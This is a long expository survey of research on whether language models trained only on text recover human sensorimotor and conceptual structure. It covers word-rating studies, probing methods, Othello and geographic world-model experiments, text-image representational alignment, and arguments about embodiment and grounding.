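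An average rating for a word can hide differences between its meanings and between the people who rated it. Trott and Bergen (2026), in *Contextualized sensorimotor norms*, point out that a rating for "table" doesn't show whether people were thinking of furniture or data. They had students rate 112 ambiguous words in four sentences each, and concluded that ratings of a word on its own probably reflect its dominant meaning. The students also disagreed with one another, especially about actions. On average, a student's ratings correlated with everyone else's at 0.64 for sensory ratings but only about 0.47 for action ratings. (A correlation of 1 here means two sets of ratings put the words in the same order, and 0 means the orders are unrelated.) A model that does badly on action ratings may therefore be failing at a task on which people also disagree.

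### Pasta, noodles and a rose

The simplest comparison takes one scale at a time and checks whether the model and people order the words alike. Representational similarity analysis compares two systems by whether they place the same pairs of items close together or far apart. The ratings in this example are invented:

| Word | Person: smell | Person: taste | Model: smell | Model: taste |
|---|---|---|---|---|
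| Pasta | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Noodles | 2 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Rose | 5 | 0 | 5 | 2 |

The model and the person rank the words in the same order on each scale. Both rate noodles lowest for smell and highest for taste, and the rose highest for smell and lowest for taste. To compare the overall patterns, we can treat a word's ratings as its position on a map and measure the straight-line distance between each pair of words. For the person, the distance from pasta to noodles is √((3 − 2)² + (4 − 5)²), or about 1.4.

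| Pair | Distance for the person | Distance for the model |
|---|---|---|
| Pasta and noodles | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| Pasta and rose | 4.5 | 1.4 |
| Noodles and rose | 5.8 | 5.0 |

The person places pasta close to noodles, while the model places it closer to the rose. From shortest to longest, the three pairs rank 1, 2 and 3 for the person and 2, 1 and 3 for the model. The rank correlation, calculated from the differences between these ranks, is

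1 − 6 × (1² + 1² + 0²) / (3 × (3² − 1)) = 0.5

A model that halved all the person's ratings would score 1, because the method compares only the arrangement of the words, not how high the ratings are. Real studies use more scales and many more words, and even 50 words make 1,225 pairs.

### Four models and 18 scales

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features* (2025), Xu, Peng and colleagues made both kinds of comparison for about 4,442 words. They tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from OpenAI, and PaLM and Gemini from Google. Besides the 11 Lancaster scales, they used seven from the Glasgow norms that aren't about a particular sense or body part. These include how pleasant, exciting and concrete a word is, and how large the thing it names is.

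The models received almost the same instructions as the human participants. Xu and colleagues first asked how strongly the models experienced a word through a sense or a movement, but the models kept replying that they had no body, so the researchers asked how strongly human beings experience it instead. As a result, the models were predicting what people would report, while the human participants were reporting their own experience.

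For each scale, the researchers compared how well a model agreed with individual people to how well those people agreed with one another. The table counts the cases where the model's agreement was not significantly lower.

| Type of scale | All four models | GPT-4 | The other three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-sensorimotor | 16 of 28 | 7 of 7 | 9 of 21 |
| Sensory | 4 of 24 | 4 of 6 | 0 of 18 |
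| Motor | 2 of 20 | 2 of 5 | 0 of 15 |

Agreement between models and people falls steadily from the non-sensorimotor scales to the motor ones, as the embodiment thesis would predict. The benchmark already allows for people disagreeing more about actions, so that doesn't explain the fall. Concreteness doesn't explain it either, since all the sensory and motor scales used the same words, and the pattern remained when the researchers controlled for concreteness. *Psycholinguistic Word Features*, a 2025 study of mostly text-only models, found the same divide between the Glasgow scales and the six senses, although it left out the body-part ratings because the instructions given to people relied on pictures.

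But GPT-4 produced all six matches on the sensory and motor scales. On sight, touch and actions of the hand or arm, its ratings agreed with individual people's slightly better than people's agreed with each other. Evidently a model can predict which words people associate with using an arm without having one, so the lack of an arm doesn't by itself explain why the other three models had no matches on these scales.

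In the similarity analysis, the results for the senses also differed from those for movement. For the OpenAI models, similarity to people was only about 0.02 lower on the sensory scales than on the non-sensorimotor ones, but about 0.21 lower on the motor scales. For the Google models, it was more than 0.2 lower on both. Only the shortfall on movement was therefore large for both companies' models. Xu and colleagues suggest that people may seldom describe their movements in writing, or that concepts of movement may depend more on having a body. If the first explanation is right, a model might do better with different text, so only the second gives the embodiment thesis any special support.

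### Whether seeing pictures made the difference

GPT-4 and Gemini had trained on images as well as text, while GPT-3.5 and PaLM had trained only on text. Xu and colleagues found that the models with images had improved most on scales that people's ratings link to vision, such as how easy something is to imagine. The strength of a scale's link to vision accounted for about 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and about 26% in Gemini's over PaLM.

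However, the models in each pair also differ in size and in the rest of their training, so the images may not have caused the improvement. One reason for doubt is that GPT-4 also did much better than GPT-3.5 on taste, which pictures don't convey and which has almost no correlation with vision in people's ratings (0.01). GPT-3.5's agreement with individuals was 2.79 standard deviations below the human benchmark, and GPT-4's was only 0.05 below. DeepSeek-V3, a later text-only model, also performed about as well as GPT-4 overall. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that the companies disclose too little about training to isolate the effect of images. That would require models that differ only in whether they were trained on images.

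### Training a model to rate words

Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, tried to close the gap without adding sensory input. They fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a smaller model related to GPT-4, which means they trained the finished model a little further on examples of a particular task. The examples were the Lancaster ratings of 2,358 English words on all 11 scales. They then tested the model on 1,572 other words.

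The similarity between the model's arrangement of these new words and people's rose from 0.192 to 0.724. On Dutch words, which this version had not been trained on, similarity rose from 0.125 to 0.641. A version trained on Dutch ratings reached a similarity of 0.721 in Dutch and 0.577 in English. The Dutch ratings cover only the senses, but the Dutch-trained version also improved on the English motor scales, from 0.105 to 0.345.

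The ratings of 2,358 words could hardly have supplied information about which of 1,572 other words people connect with the mouth or the ears if the original model had no such information. Wu and colleagues give the example of "shouter". The original model's ratings for this word were fairly flat, while the fine-tuned model gave high ratings for hearing and the mouth, as people do. The original model must already have had some information about shouting, which fine-tuning trained it to use when choosing a number. Related words, such as "shout", may have been among the training examples, but the model would still have needed information connecting them to "shouter".

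The original model's score for vision also suggests a problem with how the model was asked. Its ratings correlated with people's at −0.08, slightly worse than random numbers, although GPT-4o-mini had trained on images. A model that can describe a photograph presumably has some information about which things people can see. Wu and colleagues asked about one word at a time and allowed only a number in reply. Xu and colleagues had given their models lists of 58 words, beginning with five that the human participants also rated first to get used to the scale. This may partly explain the difference in results, though GPT-4o-mini is also smaller than GPT-4.

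Another result makes it harder to say that the knowledge was there all along. Wu and colleagues trained a third version on multiple-choice questions about perception instead of ratings. Its ratings improved much less, and on five of the 11 scales it did no better than the original. If fine-tuning had given the model a general grasp of what people perceive, one would expect practice at these questions to help more with ratings. They didn't report whether practice at ratings helps with the questions. Still, the likeliest explanation is that the model already had much of the relevant information, and that fine-tuning mostly taught it to express it as ratings. Either way, the new skill came from text and numbers, and the training gave the model no contact with shouting itself.

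### Listing properties and rating them

A question that names a sense shows the model what to consider, but people usually think about a word without such help. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) instead asked 21 models to list whatever properties, situations or associations came to mind for abstract words such as "justice". For "sympathy", a person might list a hug (counted as sensory or motor), friends (social), joy (an internal state) and the sun (a verbal association). The researchers then checked whether models and people gave each kind of property to the same words.

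For comparison, the researchers had the same models rate words on 14 scales, including colour, taste and smell, emotion, morality and movement. In the table, the human ceiling is roughly the correlation expected between the ratings of two separate groups of people.

| Task | Words | Best model | Human ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing properties of abstract words | 293 | 0.38 | 0.97 |
| Giving clues to abstract words | 235 | 0.37 | 0.92 |
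| Giving clues to concrete words | 119 | 0.53 | 0.92 |
| Rating words on 14 scales | 751 | 0.76 | 0.87 |

The best model was only about 0.1 below the ceiling when rating words, but more than 0.5 below it when listing properties of abstract words. The use of different words in each task doesn't explain this difference, because on 93 words that appeared in both tasks, the models averaged 78% of the human ceiling for ratings and 32% for lists.

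Chlapanis and colleagues conclude that models can recover the sensory, emotional and social side of a word when asked about it, but don't draw on it as people do when answering freely. About a third of the properties people listed were internal states, including emotions, and about a quarter were verbal associations. For three leading models, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, internal states made up only 8 to 14% and verbal associations 45 to 48%. Larger models did no better than smaller ones.

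A missing body seems a poor explanation for this imbalance, because the models listed about as many sensory and motor properties as people did, although they often attached them to different words. The properties they left out were mostly emotional, even though people write about emotion constantly and the same models rated words for emotion well. Barsalou could reply that people ground abstract words in inner experience, so a system without such experience should differ from people on emotion. That fits the lists but not the ratings, unless rating emotion and thinking of it unprompted rely on different things.

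Some of the gap may come from the procedure. The 293 words were English translations from a German study, so the researchers compared models' associations with English words to German speakers' associations with German ones. Translation can't explain the whole gap, though, because the clue-giving task came from a different study with its own words and categories and produced nearly the same gap. The training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot also seems to matter. In a matched test, a version of Qwen3 8B without this training scored 0.45 and the chatbot version scored 0.36. Chlapanis and colleagues also asked models to recall moments when they had personally experienced each thing, but this made the models' lists less like people's, perhaps because the models had no such moments to recall.

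They describe the gap between models and people as specific to abstract concepts, but in their own figures the best model scores only 0.53 on concrete words, far below the human ceiling. Models do come closer to people on concrete words like "cup" than on abstract words like "justice". We would expect the opposite if text taught them abstract words well and concrete words badly.

The ratings also update Xu and colleagues' findings. On the five sensory scales, several recent models averaged between 0.84 and 0.89, and Qwen3 8B, which trained only on text, averaged 0.81. Small models did very badly, with two scoring below zero, so this ability appears with size. The disagreements with people that Xu and colleagues found on the senses have largely disappeared in the best models, at least when researchers ask for ratings. Movement remains a weakness. No model exceeded 0.69 on the one scale for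 it, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, one of the best on the senses, scored only 0.12.

### Features that track the ratings

Chlapanis and colleagues also examined the internal activity of two small models, Gemma 3 4B and Gemma 3 12B, to see whether it contained information missing from the models' answers. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks this activity down into many features, only a few of which are active at a time.

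To find candidate features, the researchers wrote ten sentences ending in each of 425 nouns, removed the final noun, and recorded which features were active as the model was about to supply it. For example, one sentence described friends who jump out of the dark on someone's birthday, and the missing word was "surprise". They then measured how closely each candidate feature's activity followed people's ratings of the 751 words in the rating task.

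For most scales, the best feature correlated at 0.6 to 0.8 with people's ratings. On the scales for the senses, where these small models gave poor ratings, some features matched people's ratings more closely than the models' own answers did. Choosing the best of many features inflates the correlations a little, but with 751 words, chance alone would be very unlikely to produce a correlation of 0.6.

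The researchers also artificially strengthened features while the smaller model was listing properties. Strengthening a social feature raised the share of social properties by 14.7 percentage points, and strengthening a sensory one raised the share of sensory and motor properties by 5.3 points. This suggests the features influence what the model writes.

What the features represent is less clear. One that followed the sensory ratings fairly well (0.575) responded mainly to edible things. A feature for food will match people's ratings of taste and smell even if it has nothing to do with tasting. Both Gemma models were also trained on images, so the features don't show what a model can learn from text alone. Still, they show that a model's poor rating is weak evidence that the model lacks the information.

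### "This" and "that"

The words "this" and "that" seem a natural test for embodiment, since their use depends on where the speaker's body is. Wang, Chersoni and Huang (2026), in *Do LLMs Capture Embodied Cognition and Cultural Variation?*, asked 320 native speakers of English or Chinese and five models the same questions. In one scene, Ava and Irie stand at opposite ends of a long table, with a plate of fruit near each of them and another in the middle. The participant plays Ava, who says "Eat that plate of fruit." Someone does, and the participant must say which fruit is left.

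If "that" means the plate farther from Ava, the fruit near her and the fruit in the middle are left. Among English speakers, 81.5% gave this answer, compared with only 52% of Chinese speakers. Most of the other Chinese speakers took the equivalent word to mean the plate near Ava. When Irie said "this", 86% of Chinese speakers understood it from Irie's end of the table, compared with 62.5% of English speakers.

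The models' answers to these questions followed neither pattern. Depending on the model and the question, 12% to 84% of their answers were that all three plates were left, even though someone had just eaten one. People gave this answer at most 1% of the time. Wang and colleagues conclude that the models don't grasp the contrast between near and far, and that they answer much the same way in both languages.

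The control questions support this conclusion better for some models than for others. In them, the speaker said "my" or "your" plate, which removes the contrast between "this" and "that". In English, Qwen3 Max chose "all of the above" for 76 to 84% of the "this" and "that" questions but only 2 to 12% of the "my" and "your" ones, so the contrast does seem to have caused its difficulty. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose it for 42 to 56% of the "my" and "your" questions, about as often as for the others, so its difficulty was probably with the puzzle itself. In a pilot with the same prompt and a sample of the same questions, though, Gemini had chosen "all of the above" only 7% of the time in English. Answers that change this much between two runs are a poor guide to what a model understands, and the variation could hide a difference between Gemini's English and its Chinese.

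Even if a system clearly failed, the cause would be ambiguous. The questions state in words where everyone is standing, so a system without a body could in principle answer them by reasoning about the description. A system that fails might reason badly about tables, or it might lack a sense of place that people get from their bodies.

### Image schemas in models

If image schemas (patterns such as "up" and "path") come only from bodily experience, a text-trained model should have trouble with language that relies on them.

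*Exploring Spatial Schema Intuitions in Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) tested this by repeating three psychological experiments on people's intuitions about such patterns. It reports a somewhat surprising correlation between the models' answers and people's. The models tended to give more extreme answers than people did, and models that also handled images correlated less well with people than text-only models did.

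Li, Hu and Kristensson (2025), in *Sensorimotor Regularities as Alignment between Humans and Large Language Models*, found that the three models they tested had highly human-like versions of the schemas. But the models agreed less with people about which concepts go with which schema, and they didn't combine schemas in the ways people do. In Lakoff and Johnson's terms, such a model might handle "path" well but be less likely than a person to connect it with an election, or to combine it with the schemas that people do.

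Li and colleagues then gave a version of GPT-4 information about where it differed from people. People rated its sentence continuations as clearer and more human-like than before. As with fine-tuning on ratings, the model became more similar to people without having a body.

If a schema is a pattern in how people use language, these results count against the prediction that schemas can't be learned without bodily experience. They don't refute the theory that schemas are partly patterns of movement and perception, because no questionnaire can show whether a model has patterns of that kind. Lakoff and Johnson found their evidence for schemas in ordinary language, so it isn't surprising that a system trained on it learns the same patterns.

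### Whether a different answer shows a lack of understanding

Someone who has been blind from birth could learn to predict how strongly sighted people connect "rainbow" with sight. A high score would show that they knew something about sighted people, but not that they had any visual representation of a rainbow. The same is true of a model, which also predicts ratings of other people's experience. A good score therefore doesn't prove sensorimotor grounding, and recent models' success on the sensory scales doesn't refute the constitutive reading of the embodiment thesis.

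A bad score doesn't show that a model fails to understand the word either. Many people who use the word "tourism" correctly would struggle to say how much they experience tourism with the torso. To link poor ratings to poor understanding, researchers would have to show that models also misuse the words they rate poorly, for example that a model which underrates the leg's part in "kick" also describes kicking wrongly. None of these studies tested that. For now, the judgements are mainly evidence about whether a model's concepts are organised like human ones, and provide little evidence about competent use, reference or felt experience.

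Comparisons of word judgements suggest that models and people organise word meanings differently, in a way that affects how people judge meaning. Trott and Bergen asked what best predicts how closely related people find two uses of a word, such as "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They first used the distance between the two uses inside each of 12 fairly small language models, then added the distance based on people's sensorimotor ratings. Adding the ratings improved the prediction for every model, so people's judgements evidently reflect something about meaning that these models' distances didn't fully capture. Trott and Bergen take this as support for hybrid theories.

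However, Louwerse argues that language may already contain much of what people learn through their bodies. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) ask how far one can separate language from sensory experience. If writers put what they see and feel into words, a text-trained model's agreement with people doesn't show that human concepts are independent of the senses.

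The difference between rating and listing may reflect how models organise concepts. In 2023 Siddharth Suresh and colleagues argued, in a passage quoted in a LessWrong post on conceptual coherence, that people use much the same core of a concept across many tasks, whereas a language model's representation of a word depends essentially on the surrounding text. On that view, how human-like a model's concept of justice is may depend on the question it is given. The contrast with people is probably one of degree, since Barsalou also expects a person's simulations to change with the occasion.

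In the listing tasks, the 21 models' answers resembled one another much more than they resembled people's, even when different companies had built the models. This suggests that the models share a way of organising concepts, because separate gaps in what they had learned about abstract words might have led each to make different mistakes. But the models also learned from much of the same text and went through similar chatbot training, so they could all have the same gaps.

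## What has been found inside text-trained models

A model's answers are an unreliable guide to the information it contains, as the ratings from the two small Gemma models showed. Researchers have therefore tried to identify what a model has learned by examining its internal activity.

### How probing works

Probing means training a simple decoder to read a property from a model's internal activity. To look for latitude, a researcher feeds the model thousands of place names and records the activity at one layer, which gives a list of several thousand numbers for each name. Using most of the places, the researcher fits a weight for each position in the list so that the weighted sum comes as close as possible to the true latitude, then tests the decoder on the remaining places. The model doesn't change during this process, and it never receives the latitudes.

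A decoder could score well because the model's activity encodes latitude, or because the decoder worked it out from something else. With enough adjustable numbers, a decoder could recognise each word from the activity and memorise an answer for it. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure this risk with a control task. In their main example, the real task is to label words as nouns, verbs and so on, while the control task assigns each word in the vocabulary a random label. Knowledge of English can't help with random labels, so Hewitt and Liang credit success on them to the decoder. They define selectivity as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

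On ELMo, a language model from 2018, a linear decoder scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A more complex decoder scored 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. Although the second decoder was slightly more accurate on the real labels, its score is much weaker evidence about ELMo because it did almost as well on the random ones. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions whether the decoder alone accounts for the success on random labels. If a model's activity makes individual words easy to tell apart, random labels will also be easier to memorise.

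Researchers can also run the same decoder on an untrained copy of the network, or check how much the input gives away by itself. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, calls the score that a decoder can reach from simple features of the input, without any language model, the floor. If a probe scores R, the floor is F and the best possible score is C, the probe has recovered this share of what the floor leaves unexplained:

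U = (R − F) / (C − F)

For example, the spelling of place names is enough to predict their locations with a score of 0.61 out of 1. A probe that scores 0.91 has therefore gained 0.30 of the remaining 0.39, or 77%.

A probe that passes all these checks still shows only that the information is available in the model. Similarly, a person's accent often reveals where they grew up, but they don't use it to find their way home. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers have to change its internal activity and see whether the output changes to match.

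### Colours and directions from text

Colour was an obvious place to start, because the similarity between colours can be measured independently. In the colour space CIELAB, the distance between two points corresponds to how different the two colours look to people. Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues (2021), in *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?*, compared this space with the activity of three text-trained models, including Google's BERT. They placed each colour word in 366 simple sentences of the form "the skirt is red" and averaged the resulting vectors.

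The researchers first used representational similarity analysis to compare BERT's representations of the 18 most common colour words with the distances between the colours in the CIELAB colour space. At BERT's best layer, the rank correlation was 0.24. This correlation was modest but not accidental, since it was no longer significant when they shuffled the colours. FastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector, reached 0.23, so BERT's more elaborate training added very little.

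In the second comparison, Abdou and colleagues fitted a linear map from the word vectors to the positions of 330 colour chips. With BERT's vectors, the map explained 76 percentage points more of the variation than it did when the chips' colours were shuffled. With simple counts of which words occur together, the difference was 70 to 72 points. These figures are weaker evidence than they look because the researchers represented each chip by averaging the vectors of the words that 51 people had used to name it. People give similar names to chips that look alike, so those chips have similar averages whatever the vectors for the names are. Even arbitrary vectors might therefore have done fairly well, and the shuffled control doesn't rule this out because shuffling also destroys the pattern in the naming. The first comparison is better evidence that text carries some of the structure of colour.

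Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested whether a model could use such structure. They gave GPT-3 a prompt with 63 colour names, each with its RGB code, three numbers for the amounts of red, green and blue. Apart from the primary and secondary colours, the examples all came from one region of the colour space, such as the reds. GPT-3 then had to name the colour for a code outside that region, such as navy blue. For compass directions, the prompt showed grids of zeros with a single 1, whose position represented north, east or northeast, and GPT-3 had to name the direction in grids representing south, west and southwest.

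GPT-3could have memorised colour codes from the many tables of them on the web. To rule this out, Patel and Pavlick rotated the whole colour space, so that "red" went with the wrong code but the relations among the colours stayed the same. They compare this to someone lost in the woods who is told that east is north and concludes, from how the directions relate, that west is south. In a further control, they assigned the names at random, which destroyed the relations among the colours. The table shows how often one of GPT-3's three answers was right.

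| Concepts missing from the prompt | True world | Rotated world | Random world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colours | 34% | 36% | 13% |
| Compass directions | 60% | 61% | 9% |
| Left, right, up, down, top, bottom | 64% | 65% | 21% |

GPT-3 did as well in the rotated worlds as in the true one, so it can't have been relying on memorised codes. *Representation in large language models* (2025) cites the colour result as evidence against the idea that the model works like a look-up table. GPT-3 still missed about two-thirds of the colours, even with lenient marking that accepted "red" for "deep tuscan red". Many of its mistakes were sensible, such as "wine" for dark red. The smaller GPT-2 models did much worse.

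The experiment also fits the earlier point that someone who knows how colour words relate to one another needs only a few samples to attach them to colours, although GPT-3 attached the words to triples of numbers. Patel and Pavlick acknowledge that their method works only for things that text can represent well, and a smell or the grip of a hand would be much harder to write down.

### A board the network never saw

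The board game Othello provides a cleaner test, because anyone can compute the exact state of the board from the moves. Two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight grid. Each move flips the opponent's discs that lie in an unbroken line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, so a disc can change colour many times in a game.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small GPT-style network on 20 million computer-generated Othello games, each a list of squares chosen at random from the legal moves. They didn't give the network the rules, a picture of the board or any information about which squares were neighbours. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before. Memorising games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers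 chose one of the four possible opening moves and removed every game that began with it from the training set.

They then trained decoders to read the state of each square from the network's activity. A decoder with one hidden layer misread 1.7% of the squares at the best layer, compared with 26.2% for an untrained network. A linear decoder misread at least 20%.

Li and colleagues then took a position from a game and adjusted the network's internal activity until the decoder's output showed that one disc had changed colour. They compared the network's resulting predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, these predictions averaged 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 for the predictions made without the adjustment. When they repeated the test with 1,000 boards that no legal game could produce, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. This is strong evidence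 that the network uses the board state encoded in its activity to predict moves.

Linear decoders did poorly at identifying whether a disc was black or white, but Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that they did well at identifying whether it belonged to the player about to move. The rule for a legal move is the same for both players, so the network needs to represent who owns each disc relative to the current turn. A black disc belongs to the player about to move on one turn and to the opponent on the next. To identify its colour, a decoder has to combine ownership with whose turn it is, which a linear decoder can't easily do.

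Garg's floor, which records who placed each disc and ignores all flips, gets 80% of the squares right. The linear black-or-white decoder gets only 74%, so its score is no evidence that the network tracks flips. But on ownership, a linear decoder gets 99% against a floor of 81%, closing 92% of the gap between the floor and a perfect score. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, extended the work to seven language models, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5. They report that the models learned very similar features of the board, with accuracies of up to 99% in what they call unsupervised grounding.

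The intervention shows that the states help produce the output, but none of this shows that they are about Othello, since the same lists of moves could record a different game with equivalent rules. Coelho Mollo and Millière would add that training selected the states for the information they carry. Whether that selection makes them about Othello depends on a theory of reference, which no experiment on the network can establish.

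### Places, dates and truth

In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) looked for a map of the world inside the Llama 2 models, which were trained on ordinary text, a messier source than Othello games. They ran about 40,000 place names through each model and trained a linear decoder to predict latitude and longitude. They did the same for dates. The table gives their scores for the largest model, where 1 is perfect, along with baseline scores that Garg later calculated from the spelling of the names.

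| Property | Probe | Spelling alone | Share of the rest recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places in the world | 0.91 | 0.61 | 77% |
| Places in the United States | 0.86 | 0.46 | 75% |
| Places in New York City | 0.36 | 0.33 | 4% |
| Year a historical figure died | 0.83 | 0.60 | 58% |
| Release date of a song, film or book | 0.89 | 0.16 | 86% |
| Date of a news headline | 0.75 | 0.45 | 54% |

The baseline scores are high partly because place names reveal so much about location, as "Iowa's Dallas County" does. Compared with these baselines, the result for the world is smaller but still holds up, while the result for New York does not.

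Gurnee and Tegmark worried that the activity for "Lyon" might reflect only that Lyon is in France, and that the decoder had learned France's location from the training examples. To test this, they trained decoders without any places from one country, then tested them on that country's places. The average error rose from 0.071 to 0.164, on a scale where guessing scores 0.5. The decoders tended to put the missing country in the right direction from the others but in the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has spatial features of its own, and concede that it doesn't fully exclude the other explanation.

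The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *muddles about models*, accepted their results but did not accept that they showed world models, because a correlation with space is not a causal model. Later work has given him some support. *World Properties without World Models* (2026) trained the same kind of decoder on fixed word vectors from older, much simpler methods, and got scores of about 0.48 to 0.66 for the coordinates of places. The vectors for southern places tended to be closer to words such as "dengue" and "Mozambican". Closeness to some of these words correlated with a place's coordinates at up to 0.45, though none of the words specifies a latitude.

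*Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) helps to explain why. It proves, for simple word vectors, that regularities in which words occur together produce orderly shapes, such as a circle for times that repeat and a curved sheet for places on a map. Its predictions also held in larger models. In *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings*, Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026) recovered chronological and geographic order from models' output vectors without training a decoder, so the order could not have come from a decoder.

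These findings weaken the case that Llama 2 built a special model of the Earth, but they support the claim that ordinary text contains enough information for even a crude learner to extract a rough map. The second point matters more for the embodiment thesis, because a learner evidently doesn't have to travel or see a map to acquire information about where places are.

Truth is a more surprising property to find, since it depends on how the world is. In 2023 Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark reported a linear direction in models' activity that separates true statements from false ones. Garg confirms that wording can't explain their best results. A decoder trained only on comparisons of numbers classified Spanish-English translations as true or false with 97% accuracy, while one given only the wording scored 49%, about chance. But a decoder trained only on "larger than" statements got just 7% of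 "smaller than" statements right with one model and 55% with a bigger one, so what it detected in the smaller model was not truth in general.

### Matching text models with image models

If text and pictures reflect the same world, models trained on each might represent it in similar ways. Merullo et al. (2022), in *Linearly Mapping from Image to Text Space*, tested this by connecting an image model to a text-trained model with a single linear map, the only part they trained. The map turned an image's representation into vectors that the text-trained model took as part of its prompt to write a caption.

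Pavlick (2023), in *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, describes the results of this work, in which she took part. The captions were surprisingly detailed when the image model had also learned from language. When it had learned only from images, by filling in missing information, the captions were rougher, and one described a tennis racket as a baseball bat. The two objects are alike in many ways, so the map had still placed the image near the right concept. A linear map can rotate and stretch a space but can't rearrange it freely, so the two models must already have had some structure in common. However, people had supplied the pairs of images and captions from which the map was learned.

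In 2024 Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis, that AI models of every kind are converging on one shared representation of reality. They tested this with captioned pictures, checking whether each picture's nearest neighbours in an image model matched its caption's nearest neighbours in a language model. If the image model places a photograph of a lighthouse near one of a harbour, the language model should place their captions near each other too. Language models that predicted text better agreed more with image models, and Coelho Mollo and Millière also report that the geometries of the representations seem to become more similar as models grow. But the highest agreement was about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, and Huh and colleagues ask whether this is strong alignment plus noise or poor alignment with most of the difference left to explain.

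Shared structure might make it possible to match two spaces without any example pairs. Dominik Schnaus and colleagues tried this in 2025 with images and words. Their program compares the distances among categories of images with the distances among the categories' names, then searches for the pairing that fits best. It could recover many of the pairings, and they built a simple image classifier without using any labelled pictures. However, they also developed a way to select sets of categories that were likely to match successfully. The search becomes very hard as the number of categories grows, and it can't succeed where the pattern is too symmetrical, as with the evenly spaced hues.

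Two text spaces are easier to match. Also in 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues translated vectors from one text model into the space of another without paired examples. In the best cases, the translated vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.92 with the real ones, and their method correctly matched more than 8,000 shuffled texts. This is evidence that different models organise text alike. But both models learned from human writing, so the result is not evidence that either organises text the way the world is organised.

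In 2026 Fabian Gröger and colleagues questioned the convergence itself, arguing that common measures of similarity rise with network size even when the networks have nothing in common. When they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall geometry disappeared, though models of text and images still agreed about which items were close neighbours. Such agreement may place a racket near a bat without distinguishing the two. Xie and Alanwar likewise cite work in which language models recovered people's category boundaries but lost finer distinctions that people keep. Captions also leave out details, and Huh and colleagues found that more detailed captions increased the agreement between models.

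Comparisons with image models also cannot fully test the embodiment thesis, because image models have no bodies either. A perfect match between a text model and an image model would show that text contains much of what photographs contain. It would not test the motor part of human concepts, such as the movements involved in picking up a racket.

### Pavlick's case for waiting

Pavlick thinks it is premature to conclude that a lack of grounding prevents models from capturing meaning. She borrows a distinction from cognitive science between performance, how well a system does on a test, and competence, its underlying ability. A model can pass a test by using a shortcut or fail it for a reason unrelated to its competence. She argues that researchers can't say whether a model works like a human mind until they have characterised its internal representations.

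She also points out that most tests compare models with people, who differ from models in many ways besides having senses. A proper test would compare two models with identical language training, only one of which was grounded. She and her colleagues once tried this with language from cooking videos and found no difference. She doesn't treat the result as support for her view, because the subject was so narrow and they might have trained the grounded model badly.

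Her positive argument is about isomorphism, a mapping between two spaces that preserves every concept and every relation. If an ungrounded model's concepts were isomorphic to a grounded model's, any calculation in one space would have a counterpart in the other with the same result. She accepts that researchers would still have to show that the two models perform equivalent calculations. The evidence so far falls well short of an isomorphism, showing only partial resemblances such as a rank correlation of 0.24 for colour and an agreement of 0.16 between text and images.

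How much this research can settle depends on one's theory of meaning. Those who explain meaning by conceptual role need to know how a model's internal states are organised, and Pavlick is right that nobody should draw a conclusion before investigating. Harnad holds that no arrangement of internal states could make up for missing contact with the world, so he has no reason to wait for the results. Pavlick replies, correctly, that philosophers and cognitive scientists disagree about whether meaning requires such contact, but probing models won't resolve that disagreement.

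Another response accepts that the models contain this structure but attributes it to people. Pavlick quotes Marcus as saying that GPT-3 draws entirely on "language uttered by humans, in the real world". On this view, "dengue" appears near the names of southern places because people caught the disease there and wrote about it. The geographic pattern in the text would then come from those people's embodied experience, and the model would only be reproducing it.

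Most of the structure that text-trained models learn surely does come from people with bodies. The Othello network is an exception, since a computer generated its games and no player had to see a board. But appealing to this origin changes what the embodiment thesis claims. If meaning requires only that someone in the history of the words had a body, a text-trained model meets the requirement. To exclude the model, a defender of the universal reading has to claim that each system needs a body or senses of its own, and the origin of the structure doesn't show that.

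## What changes when models are given vision or a robot body

If every system needs senses or a body of its own to understand language, giving a text-trained model a camera or a pair of arms should improve its understanding. The improvement should be largest for words about perception and action, such as "crimson" and "squeeze", and small or absent for words such as "mortgage".

Training a model on pictures as well as text would not settle the question, whether or not the pictures helped. If they did, it might be only because they contain facts that the text happened to leave out. If they didn't, a defender of the embodiment thesis could say that captioned photographs are a poor substitute for seeing and handling things.

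### The same model with and without pictures

Developers often make a vision model by training a text-trained model further on images with text, so researchers can compare the model before and after. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, tested 30 models, including several such pairs, on more than 1,700 items about the five outer senses and interoception.

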